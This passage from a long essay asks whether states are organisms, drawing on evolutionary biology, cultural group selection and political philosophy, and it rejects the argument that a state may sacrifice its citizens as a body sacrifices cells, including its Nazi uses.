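Here Δp is the expected change in a trait's frequency. The first term on the right measures selection between groups as the covariance between a group's reproductive success w_i and the frequency p_i of the trait in that group. The second term is the same covariance calculated among the members of each group, then averaged across groups. Reproductive success is measured relative to the population average, which is set to 1.

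Suppose half of the animals in a population help their group, and they live in two groups of ten.

| | Helpers | Non-helpers | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| Group B | 2 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The group with more helpers does better, which raises the overall share of helpers by 6.0 percentage points. Helpers do worse than their own group mates, which lowers it by 4.8 points. The share therefore rises from 50% to 51.2%. This is group selection, but Gardner and Grafen would not call the result a group adaptation, because selection within each group still favours the animals that do not help.

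Gardner and Grafen list six mathematical links between how gene frequencies change and the idea of a group that tries to maximise its own reproduction. One is that if every group already has the best possible design, no rare new variant can spread.

| Type of group | Links that hold |
|---|---|
| All members are clones | 6 |
| Members differ genetically, but all have the same expected success | 4 |
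| Members differ genetically and compete | 0 |

The middle row describes complete repression of competition. This can include sterile workers, because members need only have equal prospects, not equal numbers of offspring. Two links fail because selection may be unable to produce a better design. Suppose a colony's nest would improve only if all the workers built in a new way. In a clonal colony, one mutation in the founder would give every worker the new habit. In a genetically mixed colony, the first mutants would be outnumbered, so the nest would not improve and the mutation would not spread.

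Mechanisms such as policing cannot be adaptations of the group, because they have to suppress competition within it before selection can shape it as a unit. They must evolve for some other reason, such as the genetic interests of the individual workers in an insect colony. By the same reasoning, a police force cannot be explained by assuming that the state was already an organism that needed one.

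### Five cases

| | Queller and Strassmann's test | Gardner and Grafen's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Human body | Passes | Very nearly holds, because the cells are clones |
| Honeybee colony | Passes | Holds in part, because policing represses competition |
| Cell with mitochondria | Passes, as an egalitarian organism | Roughly holds among the mitochondria |
| Army unit | Fails | Fails |
| Nation-state | Fails | Fails |

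A human body does not meet either standard perfectly, because mutation produces cheating cells. Gardner and Grafen accept that no real species will be entirely free of selection within the group, but they think the idea of group adaptation is still useful where such selection has a negligible effect.

Gardner and Grafen consider honeybee colonies obvious candidates for superorganisms. The workers are far from being clones, but so few of them lay eggs that most of the colony's traits make sense as ways to maximise its reproduction. Earlier biologists often treated sterile workers as the hallmark of a superorganism. Gardner and Grafen disagree, because a clonal group would qualify without any sterile members, and sterile workers can still be in conflict over how many males and females the colony raises.

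The cell is harder to judge, because Gardner and Grafen's model covers groups of like members, not the union of a nucleus with mitochondria. That union is very close. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes of their own, and the nucleus supplies nearly all of the thousand or more proteins they need. Some conflict remains, though *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding the Origin of Eukaryotes* recounts that early advocates of the theory that mitochondria and similar cell parts descend from bacteria presented it as an alternative to Darwinian conflict. In yeast, some mitochondria that have lost most of their DNA displace the normal ones, although the cells that inherit them grow slowly. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, so those within a cell are nearly clones and have less to compete over.

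Soldiers under fire may cooperate as closely as any insects, but their cooperation is conditional. In the spring of 1917, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers in nearly half of the French army's divisions refused to attack, though most were still willing to defend their trenches. General Philippe Pétain restored order with courts martial, more leave and better food. An army unit is also part of a larger whole, as a liver is, so it does not qualify as an organism. Nor does it reproduce, and its soldiers have children of their own.

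A nation-state meets that part of the test because there is no equally unified body above it. It fails on cooperation because its citizens, though they cooperate a great deal, also compete openly for office, income and land, and many states protect their right to do so. Citizens also have loyalties that cross the state's borders. Catholics in Poland and Brazil, for example, look to the same pope. A state may be a legal person, as a company may, but that does not make either one an organism.

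A nation-state fails Gardner and Grafen's condition even more clearly, because citizens differ in their genes and in how many children they have. The biologist Richard Alexander pointed out that laws against polygamy make people's chances to reproduce more equal, but some couples still have no children and others have ten.

States arguably differ mostly in culture rather than genes, so the condition can also be applied to customs, which would have to compete only between states. But parties, churches, newspapers and firms compete for followers inside every free country, and a habit such as tax evasion can spread among citizens while it weakens the state.

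### How states would have to reproduce

A state that fails these tests today might still be on the way to passing them. In what biologists call a major transition in individuality, formerly independent units become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. Examples are the evolution of animals from single cells and of insect colonies from solitary insects.

Natural selection can shape the new units only if they vary, their offspring resemble them, and some leave more offspring than others because of their differences. States vary, but their offspring are harder to identify.

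*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) builds on the biologist Daniel McShea's distinction between three ways selection can operate. Things can become common by lasting, as hard rocks do on an eroding coast, by growing, or by making copies of themselves. McShea holds that only copying produces the complex adaptations of a fully developed organism, and that human societies probably evolve mainly by lasting and growing.

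Conquest fits his description. When Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, one state grew and another disappeared, but no new state formed. The winner's institutions do not always replace the loser's, either. The Manchus who took Beijing in 1644 kept much of the administration of the Chinese dynasty they replaced, including its civil service examinations.

Secession creates new states that can closely resemble the old one. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, both successors kept most of its laws. But states often break up because they are failing. The Soviet Union left fifteen successors when it collapsed in 1991, while Switzerland has not produced any. If successor states counted as offspring, selection would favour states that fall apart.

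Colonisation is the closest political equivalent of reproduction. Corinth founded Syracuse in the eighth century BC, and its settlers brought their dialect and their gods. Many former British colonies still have parliaments and the common law. But the founders of the United States deliberately replaced the king with an elected president. A colony's independence is also often a defeat for the parent state. A few powerful states have had many such offspring, and lines of descent have rarely extended beyond a few generations.

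States can also change by imitation. Japan's constitution of 1889 drew heavily on Prussia's, while its navy followed the British model. Imitation does not require states to reproduce or die, and it can improve institutions far faster than selection can. However, it spreads separate practices rather than whole states, and it depends on people's judgement of what works.

Faithful inheritance matters most when improvements have to build on one another. If each daughter state retains half of what made its parent distinctive, a great-great-grandchild retains about 6% (0.5⁴) of what made the original state distinctive. A letter of human DNA changes about once in every hundred million times it is copied from parent to child, so it has a 99.999% chance of staying unchanged for a thousand generations.

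The number of trials is also small. The United Nations has fewer than 200 members. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states between 1816 and 2000, of which 66 died, very few of them by violence after 1945. More bacteria can be born and die in a drop of liquid in an afternoon.

### Clan extinction in New Guinea

Smaller and shorter-lived groups should provide a better test. In cultural group selection, some groups are more successful than others because of their customs, and those customs spread. In 1995 the anthropologists Joseph Soltis and Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson used reports of warfare between clans in New Guinea to estimate how fast this process could work.

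In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin reports figures from Soltis and colleagues on how often clans disappear. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans disappeared in a 25-year generation. In other New Guinean groups the share ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a custom that benefits the group would take about 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most clans.

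A simple calculation shows why a helpful custom would take about this many centuries to spread. Suppose clans with the custom never disappear, clans without it disappear at the observed rate, e per generation, and the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) each generation. For the custom to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, this ratio must rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9.

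| Clans that disappear per generation | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 272 | about 6,800 |
| 16.7% | 24 | about 600 |
| 18% | 22 | about 550 |
| 31.3% | 12 | about 290 |

These times are underestimates, because few customs can protect a clan completely. A custom that only halves the risk would take about 1,150 years to spread at the median rate. Several customs can spread at once, but those that build on earlier ones have to spread one after another, and the oldest states are only about 5,000 years old.

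Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that when a clan went "extinct" after a defeat, its members had usually fled to other clans, which took them in. Such mixing would soon have erased the genetic differences between clans, but customs can survive it if newcomers copy the majority or are punished for not doing so.

The New Guinea records contained little information about which customs helped clans win, so Richerson and colleagues cite a better documented case from southern Sudan. Among the Nuer, customs governing the cattle that a groom's family gives for a bride helped maintain larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka. The Nuer could gather larger forces, and in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense. Many defeated Dinka joined Nuer tribes. This is good evidence that a custom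 can spread through competition between groups, but it concerns a single advantage in war, not a whole set of institutions.

Frequent extinction also did not turn New Guinea's clans into states. Turchin suggests that mountains and forest kept warfare local, so clans fought others who spoke the same language. Whole language groups rarely disappeared, and the island still has more than a thousand languages. But on the open steppe of Eurasia, a few peoples repeatedly displaced others over thousands of kilometres. If he is right, the extinction rate for clans is weak evidence about selection among larger societies, which die out much less often.

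### Is humanity in the middle of a transition?

Some researchers think that human groups have become, or are becoming, adapted units. In *Human cultures are primarily adaptive at the group level*, the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson recommends looking for what each custom does for the group. He accepts that some customs are accidents or by-products and that others no longer suit their surroundings, and he wants researchers to test the rival explanations for each trait.

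His method is reasonable, but a useful custom is not necessarily a group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen object to earlier work by Wilson and others that treats any response to selection between groups as group adaptation, even when members of the same group compete with each other. A custom may also help the group because somebody designed it to, or because it benefits the people who follow it, as keeping to one side of the road does.

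The psychologist Selin Kesebir (2012) compared human groups with beehives. People who identify with a group communicate, act together and settle conflicts in its favour, so identification works somewhat like a switch for group behaviour. But people can belong to many groups and move between them, and Kesebir thought this made "superorganism" the wrong description of human evolution as a whole. Her account fits a nation-state better when citizens identify strongly with it, as when a crowd sings the national anthem, than when they carry out routine duties such as filing tax returns.

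In 2021, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main way in which people inherit useful adaptations. They expect this shift to turn societies into cultural superorganisms, because many cultural adaptations belong to groups. They developed the argument in 2025, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a transition in human evolution*, with examples such as eyeglasses and caesarean births, which solve problems once left to natural selection.

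These examples show that culture can outpace genes, but they don't show that societies are becoming organisms, since a short-sighted person can benefit from glasses made in another country. According to Nejad Kourki, a new way of passing on information, such as language, may count as a major evolutionary transition in a broad sense. But a transition in individuality also requires the larger units to reproduce on their own, and he finds that societies typically do not.

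Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, tries to settle the question by tracking the size of the largest society, the number of occupations in it, and how hard it is for its members to leave and survive on their own.

| Society | Population | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Bands of hunter-gatherers | 25–40 per band | 2–4 |
| Uruk, in Mesopotamia, over 5,000 years ago | about 40,000 in the city | more than 10 |
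| Ancient Egypt | about 0.9 million, later 1.6 million | more than 60 |
| Roman Empire | tens of millions | several hundred |
| Present-day states | up to more than a billion | thousands |

Carmel infers that a small group could rarely leave a city-state and live without outside help, because it would lack many of the necessary skills. He found similar increases in size, specialisation and dependence in the evolution of animals and insect colonies, and proposes that human society is undergoing a transition too. He adds that the parts of this society may include traditions and possibly AI systems as well as people.

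The trend in size is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carmel records only the largest society at each time and ignores declines. His line can therefore rise or stay level but never fall, and it does not show the fall of Rome. A country that imports its food and medicine also depends on foreigners, so dependence on others is not the same as dependence on one state.

Division of labour also develops in a different order in human societies. In animals and insect colonies, the first division is between members that reproduce and members that do not, and it appears in groups of hundreds. Human societies have not developed this division even with billions of people. Carmel replies, following the biologist Eva Jablonka, that societies can become more complex simply because people change their behaviour, so a cultural transition does not need reproductive specialists. That may be true, but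 this account leaves out the process that explains why bodies are well designed. Nejad Kourki warns that loosening the conditions in this way makes the theory incoherent.

Carmel makes predictions that could count against his view if they failed. As societies become more complex, he expects governments to regulate more, meet more of their members' needs and win a larger share of court cases against individuals, and he expects the climate to have less effect on population. But a government may win more cases because it has captured the courts, which would show that its rulers have become stronger, not that society has become more like an organism.

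McShea gives further reasons for doubt. Human specialisation is mostly behavioural and usually reversible. Parts of an organism also tend to become simpler than their free-living ancestors, but people show little sign of this. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes a stricter view, held by the biologist Koos Boomsma, on which reversibility would matter even more. He counts only organisms and superorganisms, whose parts are committed for life, as products of a major transition. A honeybee worker, for example, cannot become a queen. People can change roles within a state, as Pétain did when he went from army officer to head of state.

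In 2007 the evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns asked whether humans had stalled partway through a transition. He argued that cultural evolution had favoured cooperation within groups, but that this effect weakens once people divide their loyalties among many groups. A doctor may belong to a hospital, a union, a church and a nation, whose demands conflict. One possible reply, based on Waring and Wood's argument, is that a stall in genetic evolution need not stop a faster cultural process. But divided loyalties also hinder cultural selection, because when a nation does well, it may be unclear which of its overlapping groups had the customs that helped. The word "stalled" may also mislead by implying that the transition has a destination.

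The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more generally in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, also in 2007, that competition is not enough to produce evolution, though people often assume it is. He based the argument on Price's equation. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary, strong cumulative selection needs large differences in traits and in success, a close link between the two that lasts for many generations, faithful inheritance, a supply of new variation and frequent births.

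One reply is that firms do inherit know-how. Steven Klepper and Sally Sleeper found in 2005 that new laser companies acquired it from the firms their founders had left. Defenders of cultural evolution can add that practices may be copied more faithfully than whole firms. Double-entry bookkeeping, for example, has survived for centuries, while the merchants' houses that first used it have vanished. Both points are sound, but they support the evolution of practices rather than of whole firms. A state can likewise contain a well-tested accounting method, jury system and vaccination programme even if the three have never been tested together.

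### Good parts and untested wholes

No state has the kind of history that gave animal bodies their fine design. An animal's ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, while millions of other individuals with slightly different hearts or blood vessels did not. The heart also had to work with the lungs and kidneys at every stage of this history, because an animal reproduces with all of its organs or not at all, whereas a state can last for centuries with a good navy and a bad tax system.

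Even so, selection has not made bodies perfect. The nerve that controls much of a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down to the chest and back up the neck, a detour of several metres that results from its ancestors' anatomy. Selection gives us less reason to expect states to be well designed, but people can foresee a state's problems and rearrange several institutions at once. Whether they succeed has to be judged from the institutions they build.

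The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that traditional rules may contain more wisdom than anyone can explain, because groups that followed them prospered and grew. His argument is strongest for rules that many communities have tried and could have abandoned, such as rules for sharing water between neighbouring villages. It is weaker for a national institution that has existed in one country and has powerful beneficiaries. For example, by 1789 the French crown had sold some 70,000 public offices, which their owners could usually sell or leave to their heirs. The system lasted for centuries because the owners profited from it and the treasury could not afford to buy them out.

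In 1961 the immunologist Jacques Miller removed the thymus from newborn mice and found that they could not develop a normal immune system. Many physicians had thought the organ was useless in adults and perhaps in children too, but one who guessed that it must do something, because evolution had kept it, would have been right. Someone who assumed that France's saleable offices must benefit the country, because they had lasted, would have been wrong, since the offices lasted because they served their owners' interests.

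## Whose good the whole serves

French taxpayers who owned no saleable offices still had to help pay for them, and could fairly complain that the state served the owners at their expense. Bodies kill cells in huge numbers, but this gives the cells no such grounds for complaint. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* produces 1,090 body cells as it develops, and 131 of them destroy themselves, nearly the same ones in every worm. Human fingers separate in the womb because the cells between them die. Some writers have argued that a state may sacrifice its citizens in the same way.

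### The argument from sacrifice

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945), quotes an early version from Plato's *Statesman*. True rulers may kill or banish citizens to purge the state for its good, provided they act with knowledge and justice and make the state better than it was. Plato compares such rulers to doctors, who may cut or burn a patient to effect a cure. Written out in steps, the argument is:

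1. A body may sacrifice some of its cells for its own good.
2. It may do so because the cells are parts of a larger living whole.
3. A state is also a larger living whole, and its citizens are the parts.
4. A state may therefore sacrifice some of its citizens for its own good.

Few people would dispute step 1. A surgeon who removes a gangrenous toe to save a consenting patient wrongs nobody. Step 3 is doubtful because a state fails the biologists' tests for an organism. Even if a state passed them, the argument would be unsound, because step 2 gives the wrong reason.

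A person can be part of a larger living body without being expendable, as a court case from 2000 shows. The English Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could separate newborn conjoined twins, whom it called Jodie and Mary. Mary depended on Jodie's heart and lungs, and the operation would kill her. Although she was physically part of a larger body, much as a toe is, the judges treated her as a person with her own right to life. They allowed the operation largely because both girls would otherwise probably have died within months.

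### Only the members feel

Spencer had a better explanation of why a body may sacrifice its cells. In an animal with nerves, only the nervous system feels, and its pleasures and pains are all that is good or bad in the animal's life. The other tissues have no welfare, so it is right that they serve the nervous system. Because every member of a society feels and the society as a whole does not, Spencer concluded that the welfare of citizens "cannot rightly be sacrificed to some supposed benefit of the State", and that the state exists solely for its citizens.

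He relied on two facts, that the members feel and that the whole does not. The first matters more. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China linked by radio and passing signals to one another as nerve cells do. Block doubted that such a nation would have a mind, but Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Even if he is right, Americans would still feel pain, so they would keep every moral claim they have now, and the United States would be one more being whose welfare counts.

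Spencer weakened his case by conceding that people in "laborious occupations" feel less, intellectually and emotionally, than the most cultivated classes. If a body's other tissues should serve the nerves because only the nerves feel, then labourers should perhaps serve the cultivated a little, and Spencer allowed that the principle might hold in societies "to a very slight extent". He gave no evidence that labourers feel less, and the belief was convenient for their employers.

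A rule against sacrificing citizens to the state does not forbid sacrificing some citizens to others, who can benefit. A person may sensibly endure an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person has both the pain and the relief. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up everyone's welfare extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. When one citizen suffers so that others may gain, the sufferer gets no relief in return.

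States sometimes demand great sacrifices, as in conscription or quarantine. These may be justified, but the state owes the people affected a reason and a fair procedure. As it develops, a roundworm always kills the same 131 cells, but it owes them neither. On 1 December 1969, the US government drew capsules containing birthdays from a glass jar to decide which young men to call up first. Men born late in the year were more likely to be called up early than chance would predict, apparently because nobody had mixed the capsules properly. Critics complained, and officials changed the procedure for the next draw.

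### Disputes about the good of the whole

Anyone who still believes that a state has a good of its own has to say what that good is. Canguilhem, who criticised Cannon's idea of social homeostasis, argued in a 1955 lecture that the comparison with a body fails at this point. The lecture was published in English as *The Problem of Regulation in the Organism and in Society* (2012).

Doctors may disagree about what is wrong with a patient and how to treat it, but they agree on the result they want. The liver should secrete bile and the eyes should see. The organism itself supplies the standard, which is a healthy member of its species. In societies, Canguilhem argued, people of good will readily agree that child labour, alcoholism and arbitrary policing are evils. But they disagree about what a good society would be, so one person's remedy may seem to another worse than the disease. He thought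 this was because an organism has its purpose within itself, whereas a society is a means, more like a tool or a machine, with no purpose of its own. Its members therefore have to keep arguing about what it is for.

He exaggerated the agreement on both sides of the comparison. Many deaf people do not consider deafness an illness, and some deaf parents refuse cochlear implants for their children. In the nineteenth century, British mill owners defended child labour as good for the children. The dispute over deafness nevertheless supports his main point, because it arises from what deaf people think about how to live, and nobody attributes a view to the ear itself.

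People can also disagree about which whole should benefit. A surgeon deciding whether to remove a toe doesn't face this question, because the toe belongs to only one body. In 1957 the British Parliament let Liverpool flood the Welsh village of Capel Celyn for a reservoir. Of the 36 members of Parliament from Wales, 35 opposed the plan and the other did not vote. The reservoir was good for Liverpool and arguably good for Britain, but many people in Wales thought the good of Wales was what counted. Liverpool's council apologised in 2005.

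Calling society a tool leaves open who may use it, and on whom. A slave state is also a tool, and it works well for the slave owners. Canguilhem said that justice, the highest form of regulation in a society, has to come from outside society's own machinery, but he did not say what justice requires. Spencer's argument gives part of the answer, because it gives everyone who can feel, including slaves, a claim to benefit from society.

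### Competition for places

Popper attacked the claim that citizens are parts of a state as organs are parts of a body. In what he called an open society, people make their own decisions, and many try to rise by taking the places of others. The parts of a body may compete for food, but legs have no tendency to become the brain. He held that the organic theory of the state rests on "a false analogy" because organisms have nothing like competition for status, which is one of the most important features of an open society.

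Popper thought the comparison fitted a closed society much better, meaning a small group whose members share kinship, work and danger, know one another personally, and treat their customs and castes as beyond question. He wrote that most attempts to apply the comparison to modern societies were disguised propaganda for a return to tribal life. Spencer is an awkward exception, because he used the comparison to defend commerce and individual freedom.

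The contrast holds for animal bodies but is less clear for insect colonies. When the queen of an Indian jumping ant colony dies, workers duel with their antennae for weeks, and the winners start laying eggs. These ants compete for a place much as Popper described, but their colonies are not open societies, because no ant can question the rules of the contest.

Popper's point has a weakness as a reply to the argument from sacrifice. If likeness to an organism justified sacrifice, a society with rigid castes would have a better right to sacrifice its lowest members than a free society would, yet a slave with no hope of rising feels hunger as keenly as anyone else. Popper's own moral objection was instead to the ruler who aims at the happiness of the whole city and treats people as an artist treats materials. He replied that everyone should be free to shape their own life as far as this does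 not interfere too much with others.

### Socrates and the dying cell

Programmed cell death, or apoptosis, looks like the purest case of a part dying for the good of the whole. When a cell's DNA is damaged beyond repair, the protein p53 can switch on genes whose products make holes in the outer membrane of the mitochondria. The protein cytochrome c leaks out and helps activate enzymes called caspases, which cut up the cell from within. The cell shrinks and breaks into small packets, which other cells swallow before the contents can harm the tissue.

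Nava Rodrigues (2015), in *Socrates and apoptosis*, compares a damaged cell that kills itself and spares the colony with Socrates, who drank hemlock after an Athenian jury condemned him in 399 BC for impiety and corrupting the young. In Plato's *Crito*, his friend Crito offers to get him out of prison, and Socrates refuses. He imagines the laws of Athens telling him that they brought him up, so he owes them at least the respect he owes a parent. They say he also agreed to obey them, because any adult Athenian who disliked the city could leave with all his property, and he stayed for seventy years. They add that he could have proposed exile at his trial, and that a citizen must either persuade the city that it is wrong or do as it commands.

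Nava Rodrigues raises the obvious objection that Socrates could have left and cells cannot, and answers that the cells would escape if they could. He adds that some have done so and live on in laboratory flasks. The best known, HeLa cells, descend from a tumour that killed a young American, Henrietta Lacks, in 1951. But a surgeon cut those cells out, so they did not escape. Nobody asked Lacks for permission to use them in research, and people have protested about this ever since on behalf of her and her family, though hardly anyone has protested on behalf of the cells.

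Socrates' appeal to his upbringing resembles the organic theory in treating him as a product of the city, but his appeal to agreement depends on his having been free to leave and to argue. A cell can do neither, and it cannot judge whether a signal to die is correct, whereas Socrates accepted a verdict he thought unjust. He also tells the jury in Plato's *Apology* that he would disobey an order to give up philosophy, and recalls that he once ignored an order to arrest an innocent man. The *Crito* therefore offers little support for a state that wants to sacrifice people who have not agreed to obey it and cannot leave.

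### Solidarity and the general will

The best defenders of an organic view of society did not argue for sacrificing individuals to the whole. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim distinguished two kinds of solidarity. Small, simple societies hold together because their members live and think alike, which he called mechanical solidarity. Large societies hold together because their members do different work and need one another, as organs do, which he called organic solidarity. He thought organic solidarity left more room for individuality, because specialists have to use their own judgement.

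Durkheim turned to law for evidence. Criminal penalties express a community's anger at offences against shared beliefs, while the law of contracts and damages repairs relations between people who depend on each other. He expected the second kind of law to grow as work became more specialised. Anthropologists later found many small societies that settle even killings by compensation, often in cattle, so his evidence was weaker than he thought.

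In 1894 a French court martial wrongly convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus of treason. Many who opposed a new trial said that the army's honour mattered more than one man. Durkheim answered in 1898 that respect for the individual person had become the only creed the French still shared. He argued that a society that let an innocent man suffer for its own convenience would be attacking what held it together.

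This reverses the argument from sacrifice, and it was brave of a Jewish professor to publish it at the time. However, it protects Dreyfus only as long as the French hold that creed. In a society whose shared creed is the purity of a race, by the same reasoning, members should defend that purity instead. Popper also complained that Durkheim never gave up the belief that society must be analysed in terms of real social groups, although modern societies work largely through abstract relations such as exchange. This is not quite fair, since Durkheim devoted much of a book to the rules behind contracts.

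The English philosopher Bernard Bosanquet defended the state in *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899) with the idea of a general will. What I want now may conflict with what I want at other times and with what other people want. If I corrected my wishes until these conflicts disappeared, I would arrive at my real will. Bosanquet thought good laws and institutions largely express this real will, so a law that restrains me may make me freer, much as a drinker may be freer when a friend hides the bottle at his request. He thought the state had no good separate from that of its members, since both aimed at the best life. He also held that force cannot make people good, so the state should mostly confine itself to removing obstacles to that life.

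The sociologist Leonard Hobhouse replied in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* (1918) that people do not actually want something just because they would want it if they were perfectly rational. The drinker asked for help, but if an official takes the bottle from someone who never asked, and says that this person really wants to be sober, the official is imposing his own will. The objection is strong because people with power and interests of their own usually interpret the general will.

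Another reply came from McTaggart, who, like Bosanquet, was indebted to Hegel. J. S. Mackenzie had argued that society is an organism because it determines an individual's nature in every respect. McTaggart's *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology* (1901) pointed out that society could do this and still be merely a means to individuals' separate ends. A language, for example, shapes nearly all of its speakers' thoughts, yet they have no duty to die for it. Durkheim and Bosanquet were right that people depend on society and are formed by it, but it doesn't follow that people live for the sake of society.

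### The state as a person

People constantly talk about states as persons, as when they say France wants something or Iran has broken a promise. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, argues that this is more than a figure of speech. Most scholars of international relations, if pressed, say that only individuals are real, but Wendt asks why, if so, theories that treat states as persons work so well. Scientists believe in atoms, which nobody could see for a long time, because the success of theories about them would be a miracle if atoms did not exist. Wendt thinks similar reasoning applies to states.

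He argues that states are persons in the limited sense of having purposes that cannot be reduced to those of their individual members. He concludes that under physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, states can at most be superorganisms, like beehives, and cannot be conscious. He separates psychological persons, who have mental abilities, from legal persons, who have rights and duties under law, and moral persons, who answer for their actions under a moral code. An entity can be one kind of person without being another. For example, medieval European courts put animals on trial, which made the animals legal persons although they understood nothing of the proceedings.

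Wendt sees a danger in his conclusion that states are real. If only individuals were real, it would seem to follow that only individuals have rights, which gives liberals an easy defence against people who make claims on a state's behalf. He warns that losing this defence could lead to fascism, genocide and war. He wants to keep individual rights, but thinks liberals need another way to justify them.

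Spencer's argument requires only that citizens can suffer and that a state's purposes give it no right to override them. It can hold even if states are real. If a firm aims to dominate the typewriter market and fails, nobody is harmed merely because the aim failed. East Germany had purposes, a seat at the United Nations and an army, and it ceased to exist on 3 October 1990. Many East Germans later lost their jobs, which seriously harmed them, but the state itself was not a further victim.

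Wendt's critics make related objections. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005) faults him for neglecting the moral side of being a person. It questions whether any state is ever the perfect corporate agent he describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. The suspicion is reasonable, because a state whose members all pursued one purpose would have no room for the disputes that Canguilhem thought essential. Hone, in *The State-as-Person in International Relations Theory*, accepts that the state is a real social structure but regards its personhood as a metaphor and locates its "self" and emotions in the way people talk. Neumann (2004), in *Beware of organicism*, discusses the idea that this self is a narrative, and a narrative cannot suffer, even if it guides many people.

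### The people's body

In 1920 the German psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the lawyer Karl Binding argued for killing people they called "unworthy of life", including patients with severe mental disabilities. Hoche compared the state to a human organism, which, for the good of the whole, gives up parts that have become worthless or harmful. National Socialists later made the *Volkskörper*, or people's body, a central image of their politics. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler called Jews a parasite in the body of other peoples. His deputy, Rudolf Hess, described National Socialism as applied biology.

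The Nazi state, which likened the nation to a body, cast Jews and Roma as parasites that had never belonged to it and could therefore be excluded, and disabled Germans as diseased parts of the body that weakened the rest. Under a law of July 1933, doctors sterilised about 400,000 people. Between January 1940 and August 1941, staff of the T4 programme gassed some 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes. One of the programme's statisticians calculated that this would save the country about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years.

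Ella Lingens-Reiner, a doctor imprisoned at Auschwitz, asked the SS doctor Fritz Klein how he could reconcile the killing with his medical oath. He answered that he would remove a gangrenous appendix from a sick body, and that the Jews were the gangrenous appendix in the body of mankind.

Klein's answer contains the whole argument from sacrifice, and every part of it that concerns people is false. Unlike an infected appendix, his victims could feel and posed no threat to anyone's life. The patient he claimed to protect was an invention that left out the people he was killing. The image also made murder look like a medical duty, since doctors are supposed to treat gangrene. But it did not produce the killing by itself. Hatred of Jews was far older than cell theory, and the T4 statistician's calculations were about money.

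People have drawn different lessons from comparing societies to bodies. Saint Paul told the Christians of Corinth that the weaker parts of a body are indispensable, and that when one part suffers, all suffer with it. Virchow, who saw the body as a society of cells, was a liberal, and Cannon thought dictatorship would ruin a society modelled on the body. *The rationality of life* questions the conventional view that organic theories of politics imply permanent inequality and come from an irrational reaction against the Enlightenment. It cites the French historian Ernest Renan, who did not base a nation's organic bonds on race or descent. In 1882 Renan called a nation's existence a daily plebiscite.

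Avoiding the comparison would not protect people either, since other images can also make them look expendable. In a toast in June 1945, Stalin praised ordinary Soviet citizens as the "cogs" of the great machine of state. The history of National Socialism is a reason to reject the inference that people are disposable because they are parts of a whole. It is also a reason to take particular care with words such as "health", "parasite" and "disease", which imply what should be done. Calling corruption a cancer may be harmless when the speaker means a practice that spreads in a certain way, but calling a group of people a cancer is dangerous.

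### The freedom to leave

Socrates' agreement with Athens depended on his freedom to leave, which most body cells lack. Cells in a tissue are attached to their neighbours and to the protein scaffolding around them. When a cell in the lining of an organ comes loose, it normally destroys itself, a process called anoikis, from the Greek for "homeless". Immune cells travel widely but stay within the body. A cell that breaks free and settles in another organ is usually a cancer cell, and Aktipis suggests that tumours may begin to invade partly because cells move away from places short of oxygen. The ability to leave can support cooperation among people, but cells that leave endanger the body.

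Aktipis demonstrated this with a computer model called Walk Away. Simulated individuals play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and a cooperator leaves any partner who defects. The cooperator needs no memory or information about a new partner's reputation. This strategy did better than every other in the simulation, including tit for tat, which stays with a partner and copies that partner's last move.

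A small calculation shows how this works. It uses the same payoffs as earlier: 3 each when both partners cooperate, 1 each when both defect, and 5 for a defector who exploits a cooperator, who gets 0. Suppose half of all new partners are cooperators. Two cooperators stay together for ten rounds, until chance separates them, while any pair with a defector splits up after one round.

| Average payoff per round | Finding a new partner takes one round | Finding a new partner takes no time |
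|---|---|---|
| Cooperator who leaves defectors | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Defector | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Defectors have to keep looking for new victims, so they lose more when the search takes time. In Aktipis's model too, defectors did better than cooperators only when they lost little by searching for a new partner. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar had concluded from an earlier model that mobility restricts cooperation. They reached this conclusion partly because pairs in their model also broke up after a maximum time, even if both partners were cooperating.

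Aktipis also tried the rule in groups, where the return on members' contributions is shared equally. Wandering defectors dominated at first, but stable groups of cooperators eventually replaced them. Cooperators won under most conditions tested, as long as they left groups in which more than half the members defected. There is some evidence from living animals as well. Female water striders leave aggressive males, which appears to limit those males' success, and people in laboratory experiments leave partners who defect.

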